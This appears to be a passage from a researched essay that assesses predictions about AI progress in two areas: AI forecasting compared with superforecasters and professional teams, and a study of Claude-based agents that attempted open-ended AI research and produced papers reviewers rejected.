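Forecasting tests their other prediction more directly, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of the best AI models and projected that the models would overtake them by mid-2027.

By July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported a likely tie. Superforecasters are people with exceptional prediction records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that ForecastBench compares new models with forecasts that the superforecasters made in a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is a good one because the institute has to estimate statistically how those forecasters would have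 done on 2026 questions.

A tie is also easier to get than it sounds. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecaster sees the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by 11 August had reliably beaten that price. An entrant could therefore do very well on these questions just by copying the price.

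Live tournaments avoid the problem of old human forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that people took the top two places in the spring round of the Metaculus Cup and an AI came third. In the next round, which ended in September, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The same article describes a developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months. That is the sixth-best return in the market's history, but with so many people betting, someone was bound to do that well by chance.

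In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the winning companies was cautious about such victories, comparing them to exhibition matches. He thought the AI's main advantage was thoroughness, since it can do a week of his research in half an hour. One system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia. It also sometimes misapplied probability and was too sure of its reasoning, as people are.

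Most of these comparisons are with individuals, but Narayanan and Kapoor specifically mentioned teams. Metaculus has compared a team of professionals with a team of bots, and up to August 2026 the professionals had won every time, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Their margin grew from 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 to 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Their most recent win was in a tournament that ran from January to April 2026, according to *FutureEval spring results*, before the AI systems achieved their best results.

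The prediction looks wrong, or nearly wrong, for individuals and right so far for teams. The tie with superforecasters doesn't settle whether chance leaves any room to do better than they do. If trained people are already close to the limit, machines should catch up and then stay level, but if machines keep pulling ahead on new questions, the limit is higher. In November 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* judged that AI equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions. But it reported that experts thought AI still worse than top superforecasters on the conditional questions that decision-makers usually need answered, such as what an election result would do to the stock market.

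### Research that the experts rejected

Research involves more than solving problems that somebody else has stated exactly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could do the rest in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent, a program that can work on a computer by itself, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and more money for experiments. One researcher from one original paper and two from the other then reviewed the agents' results as if for the conference.

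The agents' papers scored two and one out of six, both low enough for rejection. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

The two agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions about the engineering had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents did badly at deciding what was worth doing. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

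A separate copy of the model reviewed each of the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same faults as the human reviewers, but mixed them with trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats when they needed to run a different experiment.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the study, had already argued that AI would progress gradually. But Kirgis and colleagues published their reviews and most of the records so that others could check them, and a run of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways. The comparison was demanding, since the original teams were specialists who had worked on their questions for months. Many competent researchers would also fail to write a NeurIPS paper in six days, though few would stop early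 with half the money left.

AI agents have beaten experts at narrower research tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. On these tasks, the agent can try a change, see the score and keep whatever works. Games and proofs in Lean offer the same kind of quick and reliable feedback, which reinforcement learning needs. Nothing comparable exists yet for judging whether a research question is worth asking. The AI reviewer might eventually provide that feedback, but it was given only bad papers, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one.
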